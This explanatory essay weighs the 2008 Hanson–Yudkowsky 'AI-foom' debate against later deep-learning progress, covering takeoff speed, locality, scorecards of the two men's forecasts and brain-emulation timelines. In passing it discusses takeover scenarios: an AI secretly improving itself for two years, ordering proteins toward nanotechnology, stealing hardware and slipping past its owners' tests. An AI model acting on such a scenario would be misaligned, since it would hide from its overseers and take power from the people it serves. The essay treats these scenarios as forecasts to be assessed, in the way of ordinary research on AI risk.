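# Who was right in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff, judged after deep learning

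## The 2008 debate and what each side forecast

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, also called the AI-foom debate, was about what would happen once machines could design better machines. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held it in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared at the time. Yudkowsky thought a single AI would probably pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He expected fast growth to spread over many firms and owners, who would trade with and copy each other. Both men made their forecasts before deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, took over AI research in the following decade.

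### The exchange and its record

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and many of the comments the two men left on each other's posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, published the book for free. The main series of posts began on 12 November 2008 and lasted about five weeks, with guest posts by the economist James Miller and the researcher Carl Shulman. The debate had no motion or agreed speaking order, and each man complained that he was not getting through to the other. On 7 December Hanson began to wrap up because the discussion had taken more time than he could spare. A day later Yudkowsky wrote that he felt burned too and doubted they would finish.

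Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, before an audience that voted before and after the debate. This time they debated a motion, which held that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger part of the future world than the first movers in farming and industry had. The motion was about the winner's share and barely addressed how fast the world as a whole would grow. That focus reflects fairly well where the two men differed.

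The e-book adds a transcript of that evening and a summary by Kaj Sotala. It ends with a long technical report by Yudkowsky from 2013, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2013) found that the report repeats many points of the debate more rigorously and adds several new ones. LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky moved his writing after Overcoming Bias, also lists a 2014 post by Hanson. The 2008 posts and the 2011 transcript are better for testing foresight because they are older.

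### Yudkowsky: one system, very fast

In a post of 1 December 2008 (page 235 of the e-book), Yudkowsky forecast that at some point in the development of AI, "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability", which he called "AI go FOOM". He gave no date, but he did define his terms, and the claim has three parts.

In Yudkowsky's forecast, "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" meant that the jump happens inside one AI system while the others stay roughly where they were. "Foom" also implied a large jump, after which the system is far smarter than anything else and can quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. Yudkowsky thought this would probably include full molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, which the AI might start by ordering custom proteins over the internet.

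Some of these parts could be true while others are false, so evidence for one is of little use in judging the other two. If every leading firm's AI leapt ahead in the same month, the jump would be fast and large but not local. A steady half-year lead by one firm over its rivals would be local, but the rest of the forecast would still be false.

Yudkowsky was least committed to the speed of the takeoff, but he did not weaken his claim that it would be local. Ten days after the first statement, he converted human time into sequential steps of a two-gigahertz processor, which takes about 10^15 steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. On that scale he saw no great difference between a week and two years, and he wrote on page 403 that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a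 year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is hard but hardly unheard of.

Yudkowsky's forecast of rapid improvement also applies only after the AI reaches a critical point. Hanson had taken him to mean growth by more than twenty powers of ten within about a week. Yudkowsky corrected this in a comment on page 400. He expected programmers to take some number of years to push the AI up to the critical point, after which it would improve by two to six powers of ten until it had nanotechnology, and then improve further. Past the critical point, the AI improves its own design, and each gain helps produce the next (recursive self-improvement). Years of ordinary, human-driven progress before that point are therefore part of the forecast and do not count against it, which makes foom hard to refute early.

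Yudkowsky did say that some things should not happen along the way, and these predictions are easier to judge. One was an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. Another was an AI that does little to modify itself, and that its programmers push smoothly up to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, without an explosion. He allowed for smooth progress up to average human ability, though he added that it would count against him "to some degree". The last was many specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills and take off together as an economy. This was his reconstruction of Hanson's view, and he warned that it might be a straw man.

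### Hanson: the whole economy, also very fast

Hanson based his forecast on the history of economic growth. He argued that growth runs at a steady rate for a very long time and then, with little warning, shifts to a much faster one. He counted perhaps four such shifts: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He projected the next shift from the spacing and size of these. In the passage that Yudkowsky quotes on page 22, Hanson says the world is perhaps already due for another transition, which would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month.

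Yudkowsky put the economy's doubling time then at sixteen years. A doubling time of one month is about 190 times shorter, and an economy that grew at that rate for a year would expand roughly 4,000-fold. Hanson also told readers to watch for a shift, within the next century, to global growth 100 to 1,000 times faster. At Jane Street he called much faster growth quite likely, with "the entire world economy working together".

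Many readers took Hanson to be forecasting gradual change. When the e-book appeared, a post at the economics site Econlib (2013) sided with him on the ground that superintelligence would arrive "in a gradual and decentralized manner". Hanson did expect a decentralized arrival, but "gradual" is wrong for the economy as a whole. The mistake is understandable, because Hanson wrote that minds, like cities, improve best gradually, and at Jane Street he described history from a distance as relatively steady growth. He expected any one system to improve gradually compared with its rivals, but all of them together could still grow explosively. Yudkowsky pointed out on page 357 that this would not be a tame future for people, since it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun each other than that AIs together will not outrun humans.

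The projection rests on four events, and Hanson himself gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky objected that grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one series nearly assumed the conclusion, because human brains had stayed much the same through farming and industry but would no longer be doing the work after self-improving AI arrived. The series is weak evidence for exact doubling times, but it does establish what Hanson believed.

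Hanson also drew his doubts about locality from history, where the advantage of moving first had shrunk with each major transition. The first humans displaced nearly all their rivals. The first farmers displaced fewer. By his account at Jane Street, about half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over territory, and half from neighbours who copied them and interbred with them. Edinburgh, an early home of industry, gained some advantage but did not take over the world. Hanson attributed the decline mainly to know-how becoming easier to copy, one of several factors he listed that decide how far a winner pulls ahead.

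Hanson had opened the debate with a thought experiment that made the same point (pp. 3–4). A venture capitalist reads the business plan of a firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. The firm plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement, keep the main results to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, and why, if nothing would, anyone should believe the same story about a small team with an AI.

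Hanson then cited the nearest real case he knew, that of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. He had foreseen these developments in detail, years before others, and had a skilled team, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights besides the few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had failed because he missed some key insight.

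Yudkowsky found the comparison of a computer mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He attributed Engelbart's failure, and the success of human brains, largely to a difference in how strongly each process's output fed back into the process itself. This objection has some merit, because Engelbart's tools left his team's brains as they were. The case therefore tests a loop of people and tools, not a mind that rewrites itself. It is still good evidence for the narrower claim that seeing a technology's future early does not by itself let a small group pull far ahead of others.

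### Architecture and content

By 7 December Hanson had decided that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", and that locality came down to what makes a mind powerful. He named two candidates, architecture and content (p. 355). Architecture is a system's most important and least modular features, the basic design by which it learns and thinks. Content is the many small, modular features it has accumulated, such as facts, skills, routines and habits of attention.

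If AI progress comes mainly from adding content, many developers contribute to it, and common standards let one developer's gains spread to the others. The whole sector may then grow very quickly, but a single project would struggle to get far ahead of the rest. If progress comes mainly from architecture, and architecture consists of a few deep insights, a small team could find them and keep them to itself. Hanson calculated that twenty insights in a row, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply its power by 2^20, or about a million, which he thought was still nowhere near enough to take over the world. He asked what evidence there was that so many discoveries would come so close together, and said that in his own look at AI research he had seen endless variations on a few old designs, in systems that had too little content.

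Yudkowsky took the other side. "Intelligence is mostly about architecture," he wrote on page 406, and architecture is mostly about deep insights. His standard example was the Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with a rule for updating probabilities along its links. At Jane Street he argued that the last small changes in brain design must have made the difference between humans, who do science, and chimpanzees, who do not, because their brains have almost the same areas and some five million years is too little time for major new machinery to evolve. Chimpanzees have skills that people lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but this extra content doesn't put them ahead in any science.

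Hanson granted that something changed between chimpanzees and humans. The obvious candidate, he said, was language, which let people pass on and accumulate what they learned over generations. Language was a change in design, but its whole effect was to let content accumulate, and he doubted that many more such changes remained to be found. He also compared minds with cities. A planner could design a better New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because most of a city's value lies in the people already there and the many specific things they do.

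The distinction has two weaknesses that affect any later verdict. First, the border between content and design is vague. Hanson counted as content a good deal that others would call design, including built-in expectations about which patterns to look for, and he remarked at Jane Street that an architecture of a million little pieces "is kind of—content". Second, the distinction does not always match the one between local and global growth. An architectural insight spreads to everyone if its discoverer publishes it or a rival guesses it, and a firm can keep a huge store of content private. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction when he asked Hanson to separate the question of whether a far better mind is possible from the question of whether one group would get it first.

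### How a neural network is made and used

Most of the evidence from later years comes from neural networks. A neural network is in effect a very large formula that takes in numbers representing a text, an image or a position in a game, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers. In a language model, the outputs are probabilities, one for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The multipliers in the formula are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

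The weights start out random and the output is noise. Training changes them. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage for a language model, a program feeds the network passages from a huge body of text and looks up the probability p that the network gave to the word that actually came next. The error is −log p. It comes to about 0.7 when p is one half and to 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Calculus shows for each weight whether raising or lowering it a little would reduce the error, and the program moves every weight a small step in the better direction:

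new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

The program repeats this over trillions of words. The weights come to encode things like grammar and geography, without anyone entering them by hand, because encoding them lowers the error. Later stages adjust the same weights on narrower material, such as worked problems or answers that people have rated.

To run the finished model, a computer keeps the weights fixed and passes the user's text through the formula. It picks the next word according to the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training and running both use compute, the field's word for the amount of calculation. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips weeks or months, while producing a short answer takes seconds.

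Copying a trained model is easy because its weights are a file, and a second copy has every skill of the first. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. These are called open-weight models. If a developer keeps the weights private, others can still train their own model on the private model's outputs and acquire some of its abilities. This is called distillation.

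Engineers use "architecture" to mean the layout of a network's layers and connections. In the debate's wider sense, it also includes the training rule. The weights hold most of what Hanson meant by content, but they mix facts with habits of reasoning.

### Claims that need no superintelligence to check

Nobody can judge the main forecasts until an AI reaches the critical point or world economic growth shifts to a faster rate. But each man supported his forecast with claims about how AI works and how its builders behave, and many of these can be checked much sooner. Yudkowsky made more such claims, so he had more chances to be right or wrong.

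| Subject | What each man held | Page in Hanson and Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | Hanson: emulations of human brains, in two to six decades, before hand-coded AI. Yudkowsky: AI first. | 26 |
| Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense facts | Hanson: worth admiring for its bet on content. Yudkowsky: almost entirely fake knowledge. | 227–229 |
| Raw data | Hanson: raw data plus the right mathematical design will not yield human-level intelligence. | 341 |
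| Neural networks | Yudkowsky: he would not use them, and it is bad not to know how one's AI works. | 344–345 |
| Missing insights | Yudkowsky: about ten on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on causality. | 444–445 |
| Hardware | Yudkowsky: a desktop computer of 2008 could probably run a mind of roughly human ability. | 256–257 |
| Source of progress | Yudkowsky: good researchers and methods, not more computers thrown at the problem. | 466 |
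| Sharing between AIs | Yudkowsky: AIs of different design will trade little learned content or code. Hanson: standards will converge and sharers will win. | 278–281, 339–341 |
| Breadth | Yudkowsky: an AI that can replace a human in biology research will be able to learn many other jobs. | 277 |
| Winning team | Yudkowsky: a small project with a few new insights. Hanson: a large community that shares improvements. | 436, 457–458 |
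| Path past human level | Yudkowsky: programmers will not push AI smoothly beyond it without an intelligence explosion. | 275 |

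## Who has judged the debate, and by what test

Yudkowsky says he won the debate. Hanson says progress in deep learning has given him no reason to change his mind. People who have reread the posts disagree with both men and with each other, partly because they interpret the posts differently and partly because they apply different tests. Some ask which man's followers would have had fewer surprises since 2008, and others ask whether either man's arguments justified his confidence at the time.

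### Yudkowsky: reality went further than he did

Yudkowsky gave his best-known verdict in a group chat in early September 2021, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He said that, compared with what he had argued against Hanson, reality was on the "further Eliezer side of Eliezer", meaning that the truth was even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He reasoned that networks with very simple designs had begun to handle many kinds of task and improved quickly when their developers added compute, both of which had unpleasantly surprised him. Later in 2021 he claimed outright that he had done better than Hanson, judged by how history went.

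In a discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that Hanson had wrongly expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains, with little carrying over between them. On that view, he said, a system like OpenAI's GPT-3 should not have existed. Yudkowsky said he had expected complex designs to carry over between domains, and GPT-3 did so with a simpler design than he had in mind. He attributed his own error to letting himself be influenced by all the people who agreed with Hanson in the 2008 audience, and to thinking too little about how reality might differ from his own position.

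In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky also conceded that he could now imagine developers scaling a system to human level or somewhat above without recursive self-improvement, which he had told Hanson would be needed for fast gains, and that AI might stay at such levels for a while before any foom. In 2008 he had listed something very close to this among the things that should not happen. He therefore counts a path he had once ruled out as part of the case that reality is further out on his side.

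Placing the outcome on a single line between the two men also leaves unclear what the line measures. Yudkowsky has a fair case on how soon general abilities appear and how little design work they take, but not on what a team needs to build them. He had expected a small project with a few new insights, and the systems he cites came from well-funded companies running very large computations. He seems to have noticed this. When he named people who had made bold and correct predictions about AI, he credited Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, with foreseeing that simply stacking more layers would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3.

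### Hanson: nothing has made foom likelier

Hanson has claimed less for himself. By 2022 people were urging him to revise his views because of the new language models, and he answered on 6 May in a post called "Foom Update", reprinted in *Our Future*, Arjun Panickssery's online collection of Hanson's posts. He granted that the new systems performed impressively on a wide range of tasks, with relatively simple designs and very large datasets. He also granted that architecture seemed to influence performance substantially, though not obviously more than in earlier AI.

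Hanson thought other facts mattered more for judging foom. The new systems did almost nothing to improve themselves. Their goals were simple and separate from the rest of the system, and the best of them were not much better than the second and third best. He concluded that foom still looked unlikely and that recent events had not made it look more likely.

Hanson was judging the main forecast, while Yudkowsky had judged the claims around it. Hanson's test favors him, since it leaves out Cyc, and he said only that he had learned little from the new systems about whether brain emulations or AI would come first. His evidence is also out of date, because it described the models of 2022. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research.

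On 3 March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Hanson restated his position in "AI Risk, Again" and listed what a foom would require. A small venture would have to stumble on one extremely potent innovation and keep every rival from using it while its own power grew explosively. Its system would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems and act as a full agent with its own plans. For the outcome to be disastrous, the system would also have to behave very badly without its owners' usual tests catching the problem in time. Hanson called this logically possible but very far from all prior experience. A few days later, he added that a model trained to predict the next word could not try to foom unless it became highly competent at designing and testing new AI systems.

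Hanson (2023) put the case more briefly that April in *What are reasonable AI fears*. He called three things quite rare: very lumpy advances (progress through a few large innovations rather than many small ones), technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. The argument relies on multiplying small chances. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. A reader replied that the first two look strongly correlated, because an AI able to improve itself would produce a lumpy advance. If those two always occurred together, the chance of all three would rise to one in a hundred.

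Hanson's 2023 restatement of his forecast is looser than the 2008 version. In 2008 he expected a transition within the next century that would take a few years at most, with the economy doubling every week to every month. In "AI Risk, Again" he expected it within the next few centuries, taking roughly a decade, with the economy doubling every few months or faster. He still named brain emulation as a possible cause, but added AI "in more alien forms". He presented this as his existing position and did not mention the differences.

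In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, the host of a podcast about AI risk, who hoped the debate would be the authoritative sequel to 2008. It is useful mainly for showing what evidence would change Hanson's mind. He tracks the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people, and he did not think it at all crazy that people would still do some jobs better in 2100. Shapira tracks how many fields AI can work in and how well it does in each. When a model masters a new subject, Shapira's measure rises at once, but Hanson's rises only when some employer can save money by using the model. Two people using these measures could therefore honestly disagree about how much progress AI had made over the same ten years.

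Shapira also tried to use Hanson's view of history against him. Hanson held that growth had always depended more on spreading innovations than on inventing them, and he credited human success to culture for that reason. Shapira answered that an innovation would spread inside one very large AI in under a millisecond. This is a good reason to expect such an AI to grow fast, but a weaker reason to expect it to grow alone, since a rival AI would have the same advantage and might copy the innovation too.

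### Other readers

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, sided somewhat more with Hanson than with Yudkowsky in 2022. He had written a post arguing that people gave Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk too much weight, and one reader replied that he was amazed anyone could see a decade of deep learning as a strong vindication of Hanson. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson's position did not look good, since Cyc now seemed a dead end and Hanson had expected too much from having many different modules. But he thought Hanson's general view, that compute and data are centrally important, was closer to right than Yudkowsky's. He found it hard to defend the idea that a team with mid-2000s computers could find some deep insights and build an AI in a basement that takes over the world.

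Garfinkel then retreated to a safer claim, that the arguments of the time had at least not been strong enough to justify much confidence in that idea. This is a different test, because a forecast can come true even if the forecaster had poor reasons for it. In his invented example, someone says in 2020 that there is a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invades Ukraine, most people raise their own estimates, though these remain closer to zero than to 50%. Their estimates have moved towards the forecaster's, but that does not show that 50% was sensible.

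Garfinkel used the debate to argue against readers who gave Yudkowsky credit because many researchers had come to share his worry about AI. A critic answered that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting the weather, and that anyone who does it should be expected to have a mixed record. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denied that this made his probabilities unusually reliable. Originality and reliability do seem separate, and a verdict on the debate concerns reliability. Garfinkel had also warned that he had cherry-picked his examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes, so his post does not assess Yudkowsky's whole record.

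Scott Alexander, a blogger who had followed the debate as it happened, thought Hanson's position had probably become less relevant since 2008 (*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, 2022). Hanson had expected AI to start with uploaded human brains, but machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading. Alexander thought Paul Christiano had taken over from Hanson in arguing for gradual change. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had revisited some of Hanson's arguments in 2018 and added new ones.

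Alexander's reason does not fully support his conclusion. Hanson did badly on brain emulation, but his argument about locality does not depend on it, because firms can trade with and copy from each other whether or not their machines run emulations. Alexander also misread Hanson as expecting gradual change over decades or centuries. Econlib had published the same misreading in 2013.

Moreover, Christiano took up a different question, which was how abruptly the whole economy would speed up. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. This leaves open whether one project or many will own the growth. He gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

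Other readers reject the spectrum on which Yudkowsky placed himself and Hanson. One of them argued on LessWrong that deep learning mostly doesn't fit on it and contradicts both men in different ways. This reader thought Yudkowsky's idea of a secret ingredient of intelligence was looking less and less plausible. Still others credit neither man. They think the older forecasts of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected a softer takeoff and saw AI as a continuation of human culture, have aged better. In the debate, Yudkowsky had made a point of rejecting both forecasters' reasoning about how much compute AI would need.

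### 1a3orn's scorecard

The blogger 1a3orn (2023) made the most systematic attempt to score the debate, in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. To limit selective quotation, 1a3orn used only the e-book of the debate and considered only claims on which strong evidence had emerged in the fifteen years or so since 2008. 1a3orn mostly kept to claims made more than once in the text, and skimmed passages that seemed to contain no predictions, such as those on the origin of life.

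1a3orn judged each claim by asking who would have been more surprised by what happened, someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky. This test does not require showing that a claim is strictly false. Cyc, for example, still has customers, and its supporters can say that its approach may yet succeed, but 1a3orn gave the point to Yudkowsky because a believer in Cyc would have been far more surprised.

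1a3orn found five claims relatively easy to judge. Yudkowsky won on Cyc and on AI coming before brain emulations, though 1a3orn gave the second win little weight because both men had allowed for a very wide range of dates. Hanson won on whether AIs can exchange what they have learned, on whether an improvement to one project helps others, and on the importance of compute. 1a3orn left open how much AI needs accumulated human knowledge and whether simple designs generalise well. On the second question, 1a3orn could not find in the e-book any clear statement of the prediction Yudkowsky later said he had made.

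1a3orn's total put Hanson slightly ahead, though 1a3orn could also see a case for calling him and Yudkowsky about equal or for putting Hanson well ahead. A reader who gave Cyc a very large weight might reach a tie, but 1a3orn thought it would be odd not to weight compute a little more than Cyc.

Hanson's three-to-two lead is less secure than it looks, because two of his three wins come from almost the same fact. 1a3orn remarks that the second mirrors the first. Both depend on whether AI designs would converge, as Hanson expected, or stay as different from each other as they were in 2008. The field later settled on neural networks, and largely on a single type of network, which weakened Yudkowsky's doubts about trading knowledge and about trading improvements. If these two wins count as one, the claims that are easy to judge split two to two, and Hanson's lead depends on how much weight each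 claim gets.

1a3orn also thought Hanson's method of prediction had done well. Hanson had argued for relying on ideas that have already produced successful predictions, because people cannot tell a rule that explains the past from one they have fitted to it afterwards. He had used ordinary economics to predict that AI systems would grow more alike and that advances in one would help its competitors. Yudkowsky had reasoned about compute from human evolution and skull size, and was mostly wrong. The lesson is plausible, but it rests on a few cases, and Hanson's two successful predictions overlap. Hanson also did not always follow his own method. His hopes for Cyc relied on what its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from a single earlier program.

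Searching some 700 pages for clear predictions was laborious, so 1a3orn also advised readers to ignore anyone who boasts of a great track record without pointing to specific forecasts.

### How one more claim changes the winner

1a3orn's question about surprise can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. For each outcome, we estimate how probable it was on each man's view, then divide Hanson's probability by Yudkowsky's. A ratio above 1 favours Hanson, and one below 1 favours Yudkowsky. If the outcomes are independent on each view, multiplying their ratios gives the combined ratio. The numbers below are invented.

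| What happened | Probability on Hanson's view | Probability on Yudkowsky's view | Ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute mattered greatly | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Cyc proved useless | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 1.47 |
| One general network learns many tasks | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

After the first two rows, Hanson leads by about 1.5 to 1, a small advantage much like the one 1a3orn gave him. The third row turns this into a lead of about 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky. Even if everyone keeps the same views on compute and Cyc, the winner depends on whether Yudkowsky's claim about general networks belongs on the list. Yudkowsky says he made that claim, but 1a3orn could not find it.

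Multiplying the ratios may also be a mistake. One reader of 1a3orn's post argued that Hanson admired Cyc because he thought intelligence required many separately engineered skills. The same belief would make him doubt that one network could learn many tasks. If so, Cyc's failure already counts against that belief, and a follower of Hanson who had watched Cyc fail should have given a general network a probability of perhaps 0.2 instead of 0.1. The last ratio then becomes 0.67 and the total 0.98, which is almost a tie.

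Both men score poorly in absolute terms. The three probabilities multiply to 0.028 on Hanson's view and 0.057 on Yudkowsky's. A rival view that gave each outcome a probability of 0.8 would have scored 0.51, about nine times Yudkowsky's score and eighteen times Hanson's. Readers who say that deep learning contradicts both men have something like this in mind. But such a view is easy to construct in hindsight, so it deserves credit only if somebody wrote it down beforehand.

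### Too early to judge, or too vague

Christiano disputed some of 1a3orn's calls and suggested postponing most of them, as he thought only a couple of questions were ready for a firm answer. He would have sided with Yudkowsky on the exchange of learned content, because developers mostly retrain their systems and reuse very little. He would also have favoured Hanson on the value of human knowledge, which 1a3orn had left open. These two changes to 1a3orn's calls would make the count three each. Neither debater has to accept the present state of AI as the final result, because Hanson still believes the decisive period is fairly far off and Yudkowsky expects a great deal to change by the time of an intelligence explosion.

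Christiano had run into a similar problem in 2021, when he offered to bet with Yudkowsky about almost anything, suggesting future spending on AI, the sources of AI profits and the size of particular labs. Yudkowsky replied that his story looked like business as usual until the world abruptly started to end, and that both of them would extend existing trends in the near term. Christiano answered that if they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky should not later cite those years as support for his view.

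Judgment can't be postponed entirely, however, because Yudkowsky used his claims about compute and insight as reasons to expect a foom. If an AI needs mainly better algorithms to become superhuman, it might find them overnight in a basement. If it also needs far more hardware, it has to buy, steal or build it, which takes longer and is easier to notice. When one of these claims fails, the forecast immediately loses some of its support, although it may still come true for other reasons.

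In 2025 critics argued about how much Yudkowsky's current case still depends on his old arguments. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book he published that year with Nate Soares, equated roughly the first two thirds of the book with the foom story of 2005 to 2008. A reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, disputed the reviewer's claim that an intelligence explosion is a key part of that case. If the reply is right, Yudkowsky could lose the 2008 debate without much weakening his current warning.

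In a later review posted below 1a3orn's *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a reader raised a more basic objection. The reviewer distinguished the skill of forecasters from that of astrologers, who write things that later readers are likely to take for correct predictions. The reviewer argued that a prediction may have been astrology if people still seriously disagree about how it turned out after its time has passed.

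Another critic had asked Yudkowsky for a log score and would accept nothing else. A log score grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, which is also how language models are graded in pretraining. Hanson and Yudkowsky attached probabilities to very few of their claims, so a judge has to supply the missing numbers while already knowing the results. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that critics demanded a log score only when someone called his record good, but were willing to call it bad on equally loose evidence.

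The responses to 1a3orn's post give the reviewer some support. 1a3orn had expected few new readers of the debate to dispute the five easy calls, but readers challenged all three that favoured Hanson and mostly left the other two, on Cyc and brain emulation, unchallenged. Yudkowsky's following on LessWrong may explain part of this pattern, but those two calls also concern the most definite claims on the list. Cyc was a named project, and anyone can see whether a working emulation of a human brain exists, but a judge must decide what counts as content and as an exchange before saying whether AIs "exchange content".

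## Brain emulation and the date of arrival

Two of Hanson's forecasts are the clearest evidence against him. In 2008 he thought whole-brain emulation was somewhat more likely than hand-built AI to reach human level first. Such an emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. He later estimated that AI built in the usual way might need centuries to reach human level. Both forecasts depend on his judgment that ordinary AI was advancing slowly, so they are largely the same mistake.

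### The order of arrival in 2008

Hanson explained his reasoning on page 26 of Hanson and Yudkowsky. He took the apparent progress of hand-coded AI at face value and accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success was many decades off. Trend projections suggested that emulation would take about two to six decades, so he guessed it would arrive before hand-coded AI. He called his disagreement with Yudkowsky on this point modest. Their largest disagreement was over a sudden takeoff by a single hand-coded AI. Hanson put the chance of that below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

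Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive before brain emulation but gave no date. When he was younger he used Moore's law, the exponential growth in the power of computer chips, to estimate when hardware would match the brain. He gave this up because the hardware a mind needs depends on how well the mind is designed. By 2008 he would say that progress should speed up at some point, but not by how much. His view of timing was "I don't know which decade and you don't know either" (p. 682). Both he and Hanson thought machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century.

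In *Researcher returns diminish*, a defense of his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson later wrote that his estimate of emulation within roughly a century was not central. He argued that even if emulations took many centuries, they would still arrive before human-level AI of the usual kind, partly because that AI should also take centuries at past rates of progress. His forecast that emulations would come first therefore relied heavily on how he measured the pace of AI.

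### How Hanson arrived at centuries

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he returned to a conference on probability methods in AI and asked himself how far the field had come in twenty years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human ability. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He kept asking experts in other subfields the same question until 2017, about fifteen people in all.

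The extrapolation is one line of arithmetic:

years left = (20 ÷ share covered in twenty years) − 20

The answers in this table come from the *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, a list kept by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts. The last two columns show the results of the formula.

| Researcher and year | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at the same pace | Human level in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
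| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 | 2093 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 | 2192 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 | 2392 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | under 1% | over 1,980 | after 3994 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's whole sample, the same date as Mitchell's answer. Hanson relied on estimates of this kind in 2017, when he told Yudkowsky that progress averaged over all domains had been slow and that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him, contrasted this with AI researchers' estimate of about 50 years. She thought the difference explained much of his disagreement with people worried about AI risk over how much thought the subject deserved.

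### Why the method missed the acceleration

The formula works only if a field covers the same share of the distance every year. Suppose instead that its pace doubles every ten years. If it covers one unit in the first decade and two in the second, these three units are the 5% that a veteran reports. The whole distance is then 60 units, and the field finishes after about 59 years, so it has about 39 years left instead of 380.

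AI Impacts recorded the views of nine of Hanson's respondents on the pace of progress. Four said it was rising, three said it was steady and two said it was falling. In 2016 Henry Kautz reported a noticeable acceleration in language processing over the previous five years, and Jeff Legault said the same of robotics. Deep learning took hold in those years. Hanson collected several of his answers in 2012 and 2013, too early to show much of this acceleration, and a twenty-year average would have diluted it anyway.

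AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016, without requiring twenty years' experience. The 107 usable answers gave a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's sample, and 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating. Hanson suggested that the difference came from his choice of veterans. He was partly right, since the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their field gave a median of 142 years, while those with less than ten gave 24. AI Impacts suggested that most of the progress might have been recent, or that newcomers might have overrated what they had seen, and later developments favour the first explanation.

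The method also ignores how much computing power grew while the progress was being made. Suppose the computing power available for AI research rose about a thousandfold in the twenty years that the veterans looked back on. If that growth continued for 372 years, computing power would increase by a factor of 1,000^(372/20), or roughly 10^56. No machine could supply this much, and human-level intelligence can't require it, because a human brain runs on about 20 watts. It seems more plausible that each further thousandfold increase covers a larger share of the distance to human level than the one before.

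Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, which sensibly kept anyone from picking out areas that happened to do well in hindsight. But the rule gave full weight to old subfields that later systems could bypass, and no weight to methods developed since.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of Hanson's 2023 posts, makes a more general complaint. It finds no rule for when extrapolating a trend is legitimate, and argues that forecasters should reason from causes. Hanson answered that the reply offered no other basis for estimating rates and appealed only to uncertainty. His answer is fair but incomplete, because his own survey shows that the forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend. Extrapolating progress per year and progress per unit of computing power leads to dates centuries apart.

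### Where brain emulation stands

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. To build an emulation, researchers have to record a brain's activity, map its wiring, and combine the two in a running model.

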